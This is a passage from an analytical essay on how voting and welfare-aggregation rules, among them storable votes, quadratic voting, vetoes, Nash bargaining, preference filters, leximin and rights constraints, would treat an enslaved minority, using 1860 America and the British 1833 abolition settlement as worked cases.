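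Casella, Palfrey and Riezman (2005), in *Minorities and Storable Votes*, give an example with 55 people who always disagree with the other 45. Three issues are worth 3, 2 and 1 units to each member of the majority, and 1, 2 and 3 to each member of the minority. Majority rule gives the 55 all three, even though the last is worth 135 units to the minority and 55 to the majority. Trading votes would not help the minority, because the majority already wins every issue and has no reason to trade.

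Researchers tested storable votes on students at Caltech, UCLA and Princeton. Most committees had a majority of three and a minority of two, with opposite interests. A computer told students how much they would gain by winning the vote on each of two proposals, and they had two bonus votes to divide between the proposals. Under majority rule, the minority would never have won. With storable votes, it won between 20 and 25 percent of the time when everyone within a group had the same stakes, and around 15 percent of the time in five-person committees when stakes varied within a group. Students often cast a different number of votes than the theory prescribed, but they generally cast more when they had more to gain, and the results came close to the theory's predictions.

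Two out of five is a much larger minority than 13 out of 100, though. In this two-proposal game, Casella and colleagues calculate that a majority more than three times as large as the minority can always win. If the members of each group share the same stakes, a majority more than one and a half times as large is enough. In 1860, free Americans outnumbered enslaved people by nearly seven to one. Adding issues improves the minority's chances, and the researchers prove that even a tiny minority can sometimes win if there are enough issues and bonus votes.

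*Protecting Minorities in Binary Elections* (Casella, Ehrenberg and colleagues, 2008) used data from student elections at Columbia University to estimate the effect of a single bonus vote. A minority with particularly intense preferences would have a 15 to 30 percent chance of winning at least one contest. When it did, total welfare would rise in 85 to 95 percent of cases.

*Quadratic voting* also gives everyone an equal budget, but makes each additional vote on an issue cost more than the last. People get "voice credits", and *v* votes cost *v*² credits, so one vote costs 1 credit and ten votes cost 100. Lalley and Weyl (2018), in *Quadratic Voting*, explain why the price should be a square. Let *b* be what winning is worth to a voter, in credits, and *q* the chance that one more vote changes the result. Buying *v* votes then brings an expected gain of *qbv* and costs *v*². The voter does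 best to stop where the next vote's benefit equals its cost:

*qb* = 2*v*, so *v* = *qb*/2

If everyone faces the same *q*, people buy votes in proportion to what they have at stake. The side with more at stake in total therefore gets more votes, as the utilitarian sum requires.

No other power gives this result. If votes cost *v*³, someone with ten times as much at stake buys only about 3.2 times as many votes. The 13 enslaved people then have the votes of 41 free people and lose to the 87. If votes cost *v*^1.5, someone with ten times as much at stake buys 100 times as many, and the 13 win easily, but a few fanatical slaveholders would have the same advantage. Lalley and Weyl find that as the price approaches one credit per vote, the most intense voter becomes a dictator. Their model thus predicts trouble for schemes like storable votes, although the students in Casella's experiments did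 not vote as strategically as the model assumes.

The derivation still involves comparing different people's preferences. Lalley and Weyl assume that society has distributed the credits fairly, and they define the best outcome as the one worth the most total credits. They also assume that each issue is small compared with everything else a voter cares about, which is false of slavery. An enslaved man might want to buy a thousand votes for his freedom, but with a budget of 100 credits he can buy only ten.

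In laboratory experiments that Lalley and Weyl cite, people bought votes roughly in proportion to their stakes. Voters might collude, but Weyl (2015) estimates in *The Robustness of Quadratic Voting* that this usually does little damage in plausible cases. Even so, Lalley and Weyl advise against using quadratic voting for high-stakes political decisions without more small-scale trials.

Casella and Sanchez compared a bonus vote with a simplified version of quadratic voting, using 647 Californians and four propositions prepared for the 2016 ballot. Half the participants got a single bonus vote, and the other half chose between casting several light votes and fewer heavy ones. Neither scheme changed the result on any proposition. The researchers then simulated 10,000 sets of elections for each half by repeatedly drawing voters from the sample. The minority won at least one election in about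 35 percent of the sets with the bonus vote and 30 percent with quadratic voting.

To judge whether the minority victories were good, the researchers measured how much each proposition mattered to a voter by the points the voter had given it. Total welfare was higher on average than under majority rule, though the difference was not statistically significant. Among simulations with a minority victory, welfare was lower than under majority rule in 11 percent with the bonus vote and 31 percent with quadratic voting. Everyone had exactly 100 points, so the test could not detect whether one person had more at stake over the four propositions than another, which is the difference that matters most for slavery.

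### How many issues the enslaved would need

Suppose the United States of 1860 had used one of these schemes, with everyone voting and *p* at 12.6 percent. Slavery is one of *k* issues. Every enslaved person spends a whole budget, *B*, on ending it, while every free person wants to keep it but spreads the same budget evenly, spending *B*/*k* on each issue. With storable votes, the enslaved win if

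*pB* > (1 − *p*)*B*/*k*, or *k* > (1 − *p*)/*p* ≈ 6.9

They therefore need at least 7 issues. With quadratic voting, each person's votes are the square root of the credits spent, so the enslaved win if

*p*√*B* > (1 − *p*)√(*B*/*k*), or *k* > ((1 − *p*)/*p*)² ≈ 48

They need at least 49. Quadratic voting is harder for them because it favours large groups that split the votes among their members. One person needs 100 credits to buy ten votes, but ten people can buy one each for 10 credits in total.

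Both results depend on the free voters not concentrating their votes on slavery. If they spend their whole budgets on it, as the enslaved voters do, they win by 87.4 to 12.6 under either scheme, however many issues there are. To keep slavery, they need to spend only about 14.5 percent of their budgets on average with storable votes, or a little over 2 percent each with quadratic voting.

Members of slave-owning families, about one in 13 free people, would certainly have concentrated their votes on slavery, since the slave states that seceded went to war over it. If these families spent all their votes on keeping slavery while other free people still spread theirs evenly, the enslaved would need at least 14 issues on the ballot to win with storable votes and about 190 with quadratic voting.

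A budget does discourage bluffing, because a free voter who cares about railways and banks loses influence over them by putting more votes on slavery. But an organised majority can work out how few votes it needs to stay ahead on slavery and use the rest on other issues. It can also divide the question so that ending slavery requires winning two separate votes. The enslaved must then split their budgets, and the minimum number of issues rises from 7 to 14 with storable votes, and from 49 to 97 with quadratic voting.

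Even when the enslaved win their freedom, they use all their stored votes to do it. They have none left for decisions about land, schools or the laws that will govern them once they are free, so the free majority can decide all of those. If slavery comes up again in the next round, they have to use their votes on it again. Casella and colleagues designed storable votes for minorities who already had basic rights but kept losing votes on everything else. They left the protection of those rights to constitutions and courts.

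## Vetoes and bargaining: why the starting point decides

Whether a veto protects the enslaved depends on the *starting point*, the outcome that stands if people reach no agreement or approve no change. A veto looks like a better safeguard than a budget of votes because no majority can override it, and a cautious designer might give everybody one by telling a value aggregator to change nothing unless they all agree.

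Suppose any change in the community of 100 needs all 100 votes. If nobody is enslaved yet, any one of the 13 can block a proposal to enslave them, but if slavery already exists, any one of the 87 can block abolition. Everybody has standing in both cases, and nobody's preferences change.

A supermajority rule is a weaker kind of veto. If a change needs a share *q* of all votes, and every enslaved person votes for abolition, the share of free people it needs is

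*a* ≥ (*q* − *p*) / (1 − *p*)

In the United States of 1860, a two-thirds rule would have raised the share of free people whose support abolition needed from 43 to 62 percent. In South Carolina, where the enslaved majority could have won an ordinary vote alone, abolition would have needed the support of 22 percent of free people. If the country had started without slavery, the same rule would have done little to protect the 13 percent who were enslaved, because the other 87 percent could easily have met a two-thirds threshold for introducing it. Blocking them would have required a threshold above 87 percent.

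Amending the US Constitution requires ratification by three-quarters of the states. With fifteen slave states opposed, an amendment to end slavery would have needed 45 free states in favour, for a total of 60 states. The United States has 50 today. The Thirteenth Amendment succeeded in 1865 because the Confederacy had lost the war, and eight of its former states were among the 27 that ratified it.

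### Calhoun's concurrent majority

John C. Calhoun wanted something close to unanimity among groups. In *A Discourse on the Constitution and Government of the United States*, he argued that the numerical majority should not rule a republic alone and that each interest in society should have a "negative", or veto. He called this the concurrent majority. The Bill of Rights Institute's *Is the Concurrent Majority Theory Faithful to the Ideals of the Constitution?* quotes him saying that no interest should be able to use government "to aggrandize itself at the expense of the other".

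Slavery is one of the clearest cases of that, but the minority Calhoun wanted to protect was the slaveholding South. Giving the enslaved a veto too would not have freed them, because slavery already existed and the slaveholders could still have blocked abolition. It could have prevented new harms, such as the Fugitive Slave Act of 1850, which required people in free states to help catch runaways.

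Calhoun wanted each interest to have either a voice in making and executing the laws or "a veto on their execution". Such a veto would have given enslaved people much more power, because slavery needed constant enforcement by sheriffs, courts and patrols. If they could have vetoed the enforcement of existing laws, they could have walked away. "No change" can therefore mean either that the law stays as it is or that nobody uses force to uphold it.

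The Senate gave the slave states something like the veto Calhoun wanted. Every state has two senators whatever its population, so in 1848 the fifteen slave states held half the seats, although only about a third of the country's free people lived in them. In 1819 the House of Representatives voted to admit Missouri only if it brought in no more slaves and gradually freed the children of those already there, but the Senate refused. In 1846 and 1847 the House voted to ban slavery from any land the country took from Mexico, but the Senate again did not agree.

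That second dispute was partly about the starting point. Mexico had abolished slavery, so many Northerners held that the land was free until Congress allowed slavery there. Calhoun held that the territories belonged to all the states in common, so slaveholders already had a right to take enslaved people there. When each side can block the other, the side whose starting point is accepted prevails in the territory.

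### Making nobody worse off

Many economists favour unanimity for reasons unrelated to slavery. The *Pareto test*, named after the economist Vilfredo Pareto, approves a change if it makes somebody better off and nobody worse off. It has an advantage over the utilitarian sum because it doesn't require comparing one person's gains or losses with another's.

Abolition without compensation fails this test. In the community of 100, each of the 13 enslaved people gains ten units, but each of the other 87 loses one, and a single loser is enough to fail the test. The result would be the same if each enslaved person gained a million units. Introducing slavery into a free community also fails, because the 13 who would be enslaved lose. The community therefore keeps whichever arrangement it already has.

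Abolition can pass if somebody compensates the losers. The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock wrote that the unanimity test is "identical to the compensation test" (quoted in Meadowcroft, 2023, *Exchanges with and without the sword*). Some economists accept a weaker version, which requires only that the winners could compensate the losers, but Buchanan insisted on actual payment.

Liberty Fund's *Liberty Matters* (2013) endorses his view and defines the price as the present value of the income people expected from the privilege they give up. For American slaveholders, that was roughly the market value of the people they held. At Hornbeck and Logan's figure of $430 per enslaved person, the bill in 1860 would have been about $1.7 billion, or 41 percent of a year's GDP.

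### Nash's product of gains

The Pareto test can approve several options without choosing among them. In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed multiplying together each person's gain over the starting point and picking the option with the largest product. His rule excludes any option that leaves somebody below the starting point.

One advantage of multiplying gains instead of adding them is that slaveholders cannot change the result by insisting that their units count double, as they could with the utilitarian sum. If an owner restates his utilities in units half the size, his gain from every option doubles. Every product then doubles too, so the same option wins.

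Suppose there is one owner and one enslaved man who has no money. Slavery as it stands is worth 4 to the owner and 0 to the man, while freedom is worth 0 to the owner and 10 to the man. They could also agree on a milder slavery, in which the man works without an overseer and keeps part of what he grows. This is worth 5 to the owner, who saves the overseer's wages, and 3 to the man.

| Option | Value to owner, man | Gains over slavery | Gains over freedom |
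|---|---|---|---|
| Slavery as it stands | 4, 0 | 0, 0 | +4, −10 |
| Milder slavery | 5, 3 | +1, +3 | +5, −7 |
| Freedom | 0, 10 | −4, +10 | 0, 0 |

If bargaining starts from slavery, the owner refuses freedom, and milder slavery wins with a product of 1 × 3 = 3. If it starts from freedom, the man refuses both kinds of slavery and stays free.

Now suppose the man can promise the owner part of his future earnings in return for his freedom. If he pays *x* units, the owner ends up with *x* and the man with 10 − *x*. Starting from slavery, the product of their gains is

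(*x* − 4)(10 − *x*)

The product of their gains is largest when *x* is 7. Each then gains 3, giving a product of 9, compared with 3 for milder slavery. The man goes free but hands over seven-tenths of what his freedom is worth to him, and the owner ends up better off than he was as a slaveholder. If the starting point is freedom, the man pays nothing, because any payment would leave him worse off than he already is.

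Threats can move the starting point. *Liberties, Not Rights* (Torek, 1994) describes Nash as starting from what would happen if each side carried out its most effective threat. Suppose the owner can credibly threaten to sell the man away from his family, which would leave the man at −6 and the owner at 3. The product becomes (*x* − 3)(16 − *x*), and the payment that maximizes it rises from 7 to 9.5. Enslaved people could sometimes make threats too. If the risk of revolt cuts the value of slavery to the owner from 4 to 1, the payment falls from 7 to 5.5.

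### The British settlement of 1833

Britain's abolition act became law in August 1833, less than two years after a major uprising in Jamaica. The act took slavery as the starting point and granted the owners £20 million for the loss of what Parliament treated as their property. History of Parliament's *1833 Slavery Abolition Act* (2024) and HM Treasury (2020) both put this at 40 percent of government spending that year. The grant came to about £25 for each of the roughly 800,000 people enslaved in the colonies, who received none of it. Britain finished repaying the resulting debt in 2015, according to The National Archives' *The 1833 Abolition of Slavery Act and compensation claims*.

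Most of the people the act freed also had to go on working for their owners. According to King's Collections, children under six became free at once, but everyone else could be made to serve an "apprenticeship" of four to six years, working without pay for three-quarters of the working week. They earned wages for the other quarter, and anyone who saved enough could buy their way out early. Apprenticeship began on 1 August 1834 and ended, according to The Week's *How slavery was finally abolished across the British Empire*, at midnight on 31 July 1838. Someone who served all four years did the equivalent of three years' full-time work without pay.

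This resembles the numerical case in which the man pays for his freedom, except that British taxpayers covered part of the price. But the agreement was not unanimous. Some owners complained about the compensation process, and most British taxpayers had no vote. A strict Pareto test would have required the consent of every taxpayer who valued his money more than abolition.

The best defence of the payment, which Meadowcroft gives, is that it may have avoided a conflict like the American Civil War. He also mentions that taxpayers had knowingly bought cheap goods that enslaved people produced, so the money passed from some beneficiaries of slavery to others. That may justify charging taxpayers, but it cannot justify making the apprentices contribute. The argument about avoiding conflict is strong if the alternative really was war or decades more slavery. Even then, it shows only that the owners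 were strong enough to demand payment, not that anybody owed it to them. If freedom had been the starting point, the owners would have owed the people they enslaved years of unpaid wages.

### Buchanan's slave contract

Buchanan defended bargaining from existing positions on principle. "We start from here, from where we are," he wrote in *The Limits of Liberty* (1975). He thought that nobody was entitled to impose their values on others, so agreement was the only way to tell whether a change was an improvement. He did not mean by this that the existing order was just.

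In a chapter called *Constitutional Contract*, Buchanan imagines how rights might emerge among people who have no laws. They divide their effort between producing goods, stealing from others and guarding what they have. Eventually they reach a stable pattern, which he calls the natural distribution, where nobody can do better by changing only their own tactics. Theft and guarding waste effort, so people can gain from a truce, and the truce creates the first rights.

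If some people are much stronger than others, the truce may be something like a slave contract. The weak agree to produce goods for the strong, and in return they keep a little more than bare subsistence. Both sides save the effort of fighting. This arrangement resembles the milder slavery in the table, which wins when slavery is the starting point. Buchanan admitted that his account might seem "a somewhat tortuous interpretation of slavery" and explained that he wanted his theory to be fully general.

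The chapter also argues that someone who lives better by stealing than by working will not agree to respect other people's property unless they first give him something. This argument fits slaveholders well, although Buchanan did not apply it to abolition. Meadowcroft argues that Buchanan's theory gives slaveholders a veto, since abolition would take away a right they hold. Buchanan did allow reformers to override unreasonable people, but he meant people who block a change that harms nobody. That does not include a slaveholder who stands to lose his income.

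In the next chapter, *Continuing Contract and the Status Quo*, Buchanan suggested that people judge their present rights by comparing them with what they could expect from a renegotiation. An enslaved man in Mississippi in 1850 could expect little better than slavery. By 1864, with the Union army nearby, he could expect freedom. His moral claim to freedom was the same in both years, but by this comparison he would have had reason to accept his position in 1850 and reject it in 1864.

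Buchanan went further in a 1988 reply to the philosopher David Gauthier, which Meadowcroft discusses. He argued that people can judge an arrangement coercive only by comparing it with a feasible alternative. On this view, a captured man has no feasible independent life, because his captor would prevent it, so there is nothing to compare his slavery with. Buchanan granted that the capture seems unjust. The argument is still bad, because it implies that a master who makes escape impossible is harder to accuse of coercion than one who leaves a way out.

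Meadowcroft would repair the theory by adding a right of exit, so that people could leave an arrangement they found intolerable without the other side's consent. He thinks Buchanan could have accepted this, since Buchanan held that a thief who takes a wallet coerces his victim. But Buchanan's reason was that everyone, including the thief, accepts that the wallet belongs to the victim, whereas slaveholders did not accept that enslaved people owned themselves. A right of exit would end slavery, but it needs a better defence than the comparison with theft.

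### Gauthier's masters and slaves

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), Gauthier argued that people must remove the gains from coercion before bargaining begins. According to Meadowcroft, Gauthier wrote that one can describe slavery as an agreement that benefits both sides, but that the slaves would walk away if their masters removed the chains and dismissed the guards.

He argues that people have no reason to keep a bargain that others forced on them. The blog post *24. Morals by Agreement* (2009) quotes his example of someone who seizes the products of his labour and then offers a deal: "I may be compelled to accept, but I will not voluntarily comply." In the table, milder slavery is worth 5 to the owner only because he no longer pays an overseer. Once the overseer has gone, the enslaved man can leave and get 10 instead of 3.

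Gauthier therefore requires the bargain to start from positions that nobody reached by taking advantage of others. This condition, which he calls the *proviso*, adapts John Locke's idea that people who take land should leave "enough, and as good" for others. It forbids making oneself better off through dealings that make someone else worse off, compared with how each would fare if the other were absent. Without each other, the owner would have nobody's unpaid labour to live on and the man would be free. The owner has therefore gained at the man's expense, so bargaining has to start with the man free.

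### Whether the proviso depends on rights

This gives the right result, but Gauthier wanted to reach it from self-interest. In Torek's summary of his case against Buchanan, Gauthier argued that a predator's threat to go back to fighting is empty because fighting benefits nobody, and that rewarding him would only encourage others to prey on people before they bargain. That argument may work when the two sides are evenly matched. In the table, however, the owner's threat is credible, because he has 0 if his freed worker leaves and can get back to 4 by hiring an overseer and recapturing the man.

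According to the blog post, Gauthier concluded that the proviso applies only between equals, since people with a large technological advantage may do better by coercing others than by cooperating with them. An armed majority of 87 facing 13 enslaved people has such an advantage. The slaveholders therefore have no self-interested reason to accept the proviso, though they are the people who most need to be restrained.

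Lehning (1990), in *Right constraints?*, objects that Gauthier's theory assumes the rights it needs. The proviso gives each person a right to his own body and abilities before any bargaining, and Gauthier says that such rights are not a product of agreement. Lehning suggests that people should first agree on their rights, and only then bargain over the benefits of cooperation. But that first agreement would need a starting point too. If that starting point is slavery, the owner can refuse to recognise the enslaved man's right to himself.

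Even philosophers who share Gauthier's general approach disagree about the comparison. Viminitz (2016), in *Getting the Baseline Right*, argues that the right baseline is what would happen if the parties failed to agree, rather than what would have happened if they had never met. For an enslaved man, failing to agree means staying enslaved. There are excellent moral reasons to reject that baseline in his case, but it is hard to find a reason that would appeal to a self-interested owner.

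The proviso also protects people less than it seems to. Torek repeats Gauthier's example of someone who dumps waste in a river and harms a neighbour downstream. The polluter does not break the proviso, because he would be just as well off if the neighbour did not exist and so has not gained through the harm. A slaveholder does break it, because he needs his victims' labour. But settlers who only want a people gone might not break it by driving them off their land, since they could have taken the land if nobody had lived there.

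Gauthier is right that bargaining should start from a position where nobody is enslaved. The convincing reason is that an enslaved man's labour was his own before anyone seized it, which is a claim about rights. A designer who builds Gauthier's starting point into a value aggregator is therefore fixing a right before any preferences are aggregated, and should defend that choice as a claim about rights.

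### After freedom

Freeing people does not by itself remove the gains from coercion. Suppose an owner and a freed man bargain over wages for work that produces 8 units. If they fail to agree, the owner gets nothing, while the man can produce 2 units alone without land, or 6 with his own plot. Under Nash's bargaining rule, his wage is 5 without the plot and 7 with it. A planter who keeps the whole estate therefore pays less for labour than he would if his former slaves had received part of it.

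Taken strictly, Gauthier's condition would remove that advantage too, but somebody would have to work out how much of each estate came from forced labour and how far back to look. The British settlement made the inequality worse. Planters began bargaining over wages in 1838 with their land and a share of the £20 million, while the people they had enslaved had whatever they had saved from a quarter of a week's pay.

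## Excluded preferences, priority for the worst-off, and rights

An aggregator that works by bargaining protects enslaved people if the bargaining starts from their freedom. One that adds up gains and losses needs another way to stop small gains to many people from outweighing the enslavement of a few. Its designer could exclude some of the gains, give extra weight to people who are badly off, or rule out owning people before any counting begins.

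If each enslaved person in the community of 100 loses five units, the utilitarian sum favours slavery by 87 to 65, which makes this version a useful test.

### Leaving some preferences out

In *Laundering preferences*, the political philosopher Goodin (2010) observes that a rule based only on amounts of utility cannot distinguish between a starving person's benefit from food and a sadist's benefit from indulging his sadism. Goodin's remedy, which Chang (2000) takes up in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*, is to use "input filters" that discard certain kinds of preference before adding up the rest.

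Harsanyi proposed a filter of this kind in an essay in *Utilitarianism and beyond*, edited by Sen and Williams (1982). He would exclude preferences based on sadism, envy, resentment and malice. He argued that utilitarians help other people out of goodwill towards everyone, and that goodwill towards one person cannot oblige anybody to help him hurt another out of spite. Harsanyi would still include the spiteful person in the moral community, but would not count his spiteful preferences.

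Suppose three-tenths of each free person's gain comes from enjoying the humiliation of the enslaved. Without it, the free people's gains fall from 87 to 60.9, which is less than 65, so slavery loses. The filter reverses the result in this example whenever malice accounts for more than about a quarter of the gain. It could have mattered in the United States too, since contempt for Black people was a likely source of the $6 a year that would have made the sum favour slavery on Hornbeck and Logan's lowest estimate. The filter has to discard such feelings entirely because, as Chang points out, a large enough majority can still outweigh the victims if a rule merely discounts those feelings.

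The American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin wanted to exclude more preferences. He distinguished *personal preferences*, which concern what someone gets for himself, from *external preferences*, which concern what other people get, and he would not count the external ones. In his example, a white applicant favours a law school that excludes Black people. That preference is personal if he favours the school because it improves his own chances, but external if he does so because he despises Black people. Dworkin would also exclude the preference of a free man who bears nobody any ill will but supports slavery because he sincerely believes that Black people are better off as slaves, which Harsanyi's list of hostile feelings might not cover. Harsanyi later accepted the wider exclusion himself, in *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*.

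Dworkin called counting external preferences a form of double counting, because a popular person's wishes count once for him and again through his admirers. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart replied that ignoring those preferences undercounts the admirers. Chang agrees that the charge of double counting is circular.

Dworkin had a better argument, about a Nazi who wants Jews' preferences to count for less. Utilitarianism's appeal depends on counting everyone equally, so Dworkin thought that a utilitarian official contradicts himself if he also works to satisfy a preference that some people count for less. Chang doubts that this is strictly a contradiction, since an official can think a belief false and still count the disappointment of people who hold it. But if enough people hold a view, such an official ends up carrying it out even though he rejects it, and Chang thinks that is reason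 enough to exclude such preferences.

Opponents of slavery also have external preferences. Suppose ten of the 87 free people hate slavery so much that each loses three units because it exists, though they also gain from it like the other free people. Slavery now loses, with gains of 87 against losses of 95. Dworkin's filter discards the abolitionists' distress because it concerns how other people fare, so slavery wins by 22 again. The filter also discards an enslaved mother's wish for her son to be free, though it keeps the son's own wish. Harsanyi's original, narrower filter does better here because it removes malice but keeps sympathy.

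Chang thinks Dworkin goes too far in excluding personal preferences that have moral reasons behind them, such as an environmentalist's satisfaction in recycling, and would count them. By the same reasoning, a Quaker's wish to wear only cotton grown by free people would count because it concerns his own clothes, but his wish for the slaves to go free would still be excluded.

### The slaveholder who wants only cheap cotton

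A slaveholder might want only cheap cotton. He doesn't enjoy having power over anybody, has no theory about race, and would replace all his slaves with machines if machines cost less. Harsanyi's filter doesn't exclude his preference, because there is no malice in it. Harsanyi also wanted to correct preferences that depend on factual mistakes, but this man's doesn't, because he knows exactly how his cotton is grown. Dworkin's filter allows his preference too, because he wants something for himself, like the applicant who wants a better chance of a place. If all 87 free people are like him, their 87 units count in full and slavery wins by 22.

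The slaveholder wants other people to be forced to grow cotton only as a means of getting the cotton, and he would happily do without the force. The designer could rule out slavery by excluding any gain from forced labour, as Gauthier did before bargaining, but the reason would then be the workers' right to their own labour, not the slaveholder's motives.

In a footnote, Harsanyi mentioned the German philosopher Leonard Nelson, who thought that people have to respect only one another's legitimate interests. Harsanyi found no clear criterion of legitimacy in Nelson's work and wrote that a satisfactory one would be a major step forward for utilitarianism. Without such a criterion, the filters do not exclude the desire for profit, which was a far more common reason for buying slaves than sadism.

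They are also hard to apply, because people have mixed motives and rarely report them accurately. Many of the Oregon voters who rejected slavery in 1857 did so to keep Black people out. A filter that excluded preferences based on hostility to Black people would have removed part of the majority against slavery.

### Giving the worst-off priority

A designer who doesn't want to inspect motives can look at how well off people are. Suppose everyone in the community of 100 has 10 units of well-being if nobody is enslaved. Slavery lowers the 13 enslaved people to 5 and raises the other 87 to 11.

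*Leximin* picks the option that is best for the worst-off person and, if there is a tie, compares the next worst-off. The worst-off person is at 5 under slavery and 10 under abolition, so leximin rejects slavery. It would do the same if only one person in a community of a million were enslaved. It also needs less information than the utilitarian sum, because it requires judging only that a slave's life is worse than any life under abolition, not how many times larger an enslaved person's loss is than a free person's gain.

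Slavery's defenders denied that enslaved people were the worst-off. The Virginia writer George Fitzhugh argued in the 1850s that Southern slaves lived better than free workers in the North and in England. He was wrong, but anyone who believed him could apply leximin faithfully and keep slavery.

A *priority-weighted sum* is a compromise between leximin and the utilitarian sum. It adds up everyone's gains and losses but gives more weight to those of people who are badly off. If the rule multiplies each enslaved person's loss by a weight *k*, slavery fails when

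13 × 5 × *k* > 87, or *k* > 1.34

That is a modest weight, but a smaller minority needs a larger one. Delaware in 1860 had about 61 free people for each enslaved person. With the same gains and losses, the weight there would have to exceed 12, and no fixed weight protects a minority of every size.

Instead of choosing a weight directly, economists usually transform each person's level of well-being, *u*, for example by taking its square root, and add up the results. An enslaved person's fall from 10 to 5 lowers the square root by 0.93, while a free person's rise from 10 to 11 raises it by 0.15. The loss is then about 6 times the gain, rather than 5 times, so slavery wins only if there are more than about 6 free people for each enslaved person. The community of 100 has 6.7 free people for each enslaved person, so slavery still wins there.

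| What the rule adds up | Free people per enslaved person above which slavery wins | Result in the community of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| *u* (the utilitarian sum) | 5 | Slavery |
| Square root of *u* | 6.0 | Slavery |
| Logarithm of *u* | 7.3 | Abolition |
| −1/*u* | 11 | Abolition |
| −1/*u*⁵ | 82 | Abolition |
| Leximin (no adding) | No limit | Abolition |

Only the last two rules in the table would condemn slavery in Delaware. The designer has to choose among these transformations, and people's preferences don't determine which one is right.

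The results also depend on where the scale starts. Suppose a second researcher sets zero ten units lower, so that the same lives score 15, 20 and 21 instead of 5, 10 and 11. The logarithm now gives total gains of 4.2 and total losses of 3.7, so the priority-weighted sum favors slavery even though nobody's life has changed. Moving zero doesn't affect the utilitarian sum, which uses only differences, or leximin, which uses only the order. To use a priority-weighted sum, someone has to say what a life at zero is like.

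### When the worst-off person is free

A well-known drawback of leximin is that a tiny loss to one person can block large gains to everybody else. For example, it forbids a public health measure that would raise 99 people from 10 units to 20 but lower the worst-off person from 5 to 4.9. In *Can the maximin principle serve as a basis for morality?*, Harsanyi (1975) argued that maximin, a simpler rule based only on the worst-off position, leads to absurd decisions. He was criticising Rawls, who had given the worst-off a central place in his theory of justice.

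This drawback would be easier to accept if leximin always rejected slavery, but it does so only if the enslaved are the worst-off people in the count. Suppose the count also includes a destitute English mill worker whose job depends on slave-grown cotton. He has 4 units under slavery and would have 3 under abolition. Leximin would then keep slavery, because his loss of one unit takes priority over the 13 enslaved people's losses of five each. Such hardship did occur when the Civil War cut off American cotton and several hundred thousand people in Lancashire came to depend on relief.

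A good reply is that leximin should consider every available option, including abolition with help for the mill worker. If the 87 free people give him one unit between them, each loses about 0.01, and he is at 4 under either option. The comparison then turns to the next worst-off person, who is at 5 under slavery and 9.99 under abolition with help, so leximin ranks slavery lower. This works whenever someone can compensate the mill worker and someone has listed that option. Otherwise a priority-weighted sum may do better, because 13 large losses can then outweigh one small one.

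Rawls had another reply. He gave priority to the worst-off only after securing equal basic liberties for everybody, which would already rule out slavery. He also meant the principle for a society's main institutions, not for every small decision. This reply answers the mill worker's case without any transfer, but it relies on the liberties rather than leximin to protect the enslaved. They would need those liberties even if slavery made them comfortable. If they were well fed and some of their free neighbours were starving, leximin might permit slavery.

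### Rights before the count

The most direct safeguard is for the designer to give every person a right not to be owned and have the aggregator choose only among options that respect it. Slavery then can't be chosen, whatever share of the population would be enslaved and however much anybody would gain. Dworkin defended rights partly as a practical substitute for his filter, since a legislature can't separate voters' personal preferences from their external ones but can refuse to pass certain kinds of law.

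In 1970 the economist Amartya Sen proved that rights over even a very small sphere of personal decisions can conflict with a preference that everybody shares. In his example, a prude and another man have one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a novel famous for its sex scenes. The prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let the other man enjoy it. The other man would most like the prude to read it, but would rather read it himself than see it go unread.

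Suppose each man has the right to decide whether he reads the book when the alternative is that nobody does. The other man would choose to read it, so his reading it beats nobody reading it. The prude would choose not to, so nobody reading it beats the prude reading it. But both men prefer the prude reading it to the other man reading it. The three comparisons form a circle, so society has no best option. Sen showed more generally that no rule can, for every possible set of preferences, give at least two people one such decision each, respect unanimous preferences and avoid circles.

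The 13 enslaved people object to being enslaved, so their right to freedom never clashes with a unanimous preference. Such a clash arises when somebody agrees to become a slave. Chang would resolve Sen's conflict by letting people waive their rights, so that a right constrains society only when someone invokes it. That seems sensible for the right to decide whether to read a novel, but it is dangerous for the right not to be enslaved. In 1856 Virginia passed a law that let free Black people choose an owner and become slaves. Virginia also required most newly freed people to leave the state within a year, and some people asked to be enslaved so they could stay with a husband, wife or children who were still enslaved. The applicant and the new owner might both prefer the arrangement to expulsion, but the state had created the threat of expulsion.

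A right that nobody can waive would have prevented these enslavements. On its own, it would have left the applicants to be expelled, so they also needed a right to stay. Sen's result shows that fixed rights sometimes stop people from getting what they all want, but that is a small drawback when the right prevents slavery.

### One complaint at a time

The American philosopher T. M. Scanlon offered a way to reach such rights without just listing them. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), he held that an act is wrong if any principle allowing it is one that somebody could reasonably reject. People can object only on their own behalf and cannot add their complaints together. In his best-known example, a technician is trapped in a television station, receiving painful electric shocks, and his colleagues can free him only by interrupting the broadcast of a football match. Scanlon thought they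 should free him at once, however many people were watching.

In a simple version of pairwise comparison, an aggregator compares the largest single loss under each option. In the community of 100, that loss is five units under slavery and one under abolition, so slavery fails however many free people there are. It also fails in the mill worker's case, because he loses only one unit by abolition, so pairwise comparison is a better safeguard there than leximin.

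But a few people may lose a great deal from abolition. At Hornbeck and Logan's average of $430 per enslaved person, a planter who owned 100 people stood to lose about $43,000, or roughly 330 years of average American income. Losing a fortune is surely not as bad as spending a life in slavery, but a rule that measured complaints in money would favour the planter. Scanlon could answer that the planter's complaint is unreasonable because the enslaved people's labour was never his. That is a good answer, but it assumes the enslaved people's right to their own labour, which the comparison was supposed to establish.

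Comparing people one at a time also makes it hard to explain why numbers ever matter. Henning (2023), in *Numbers without aggregation*, gives the case of a lifeboat that can reach one castaway on one island or two on another. The lone castaway's claim ties with the claim of each of the other two. The philosopher Frances Kamm suggested that the lone castaway's claim balances one of the others, which leaves the third to break the tie. Michael Otsuka objected that the third claim breaks the tie only if the second still balances the first, so the argument combines the two claims after all.

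Henning's own solution is to give each castaway an equal vote on where the boat goes. If all three vote to save themselves, the boat goes to the two. It does so because the rescuer has respected everyone's claim to a say, not because two lives add up to more than one. This brings majority rule back, but Henning limits it to decisions about whom to help. He says the argument doesn't extend to harming some people to aid a larger number. A rescuer who could buy freedom for everyone on only one of two plantations could therefore let the people on both vote and follow the result, but the 87 could not use the same argument to enslave the 13.

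### Where the rights come from

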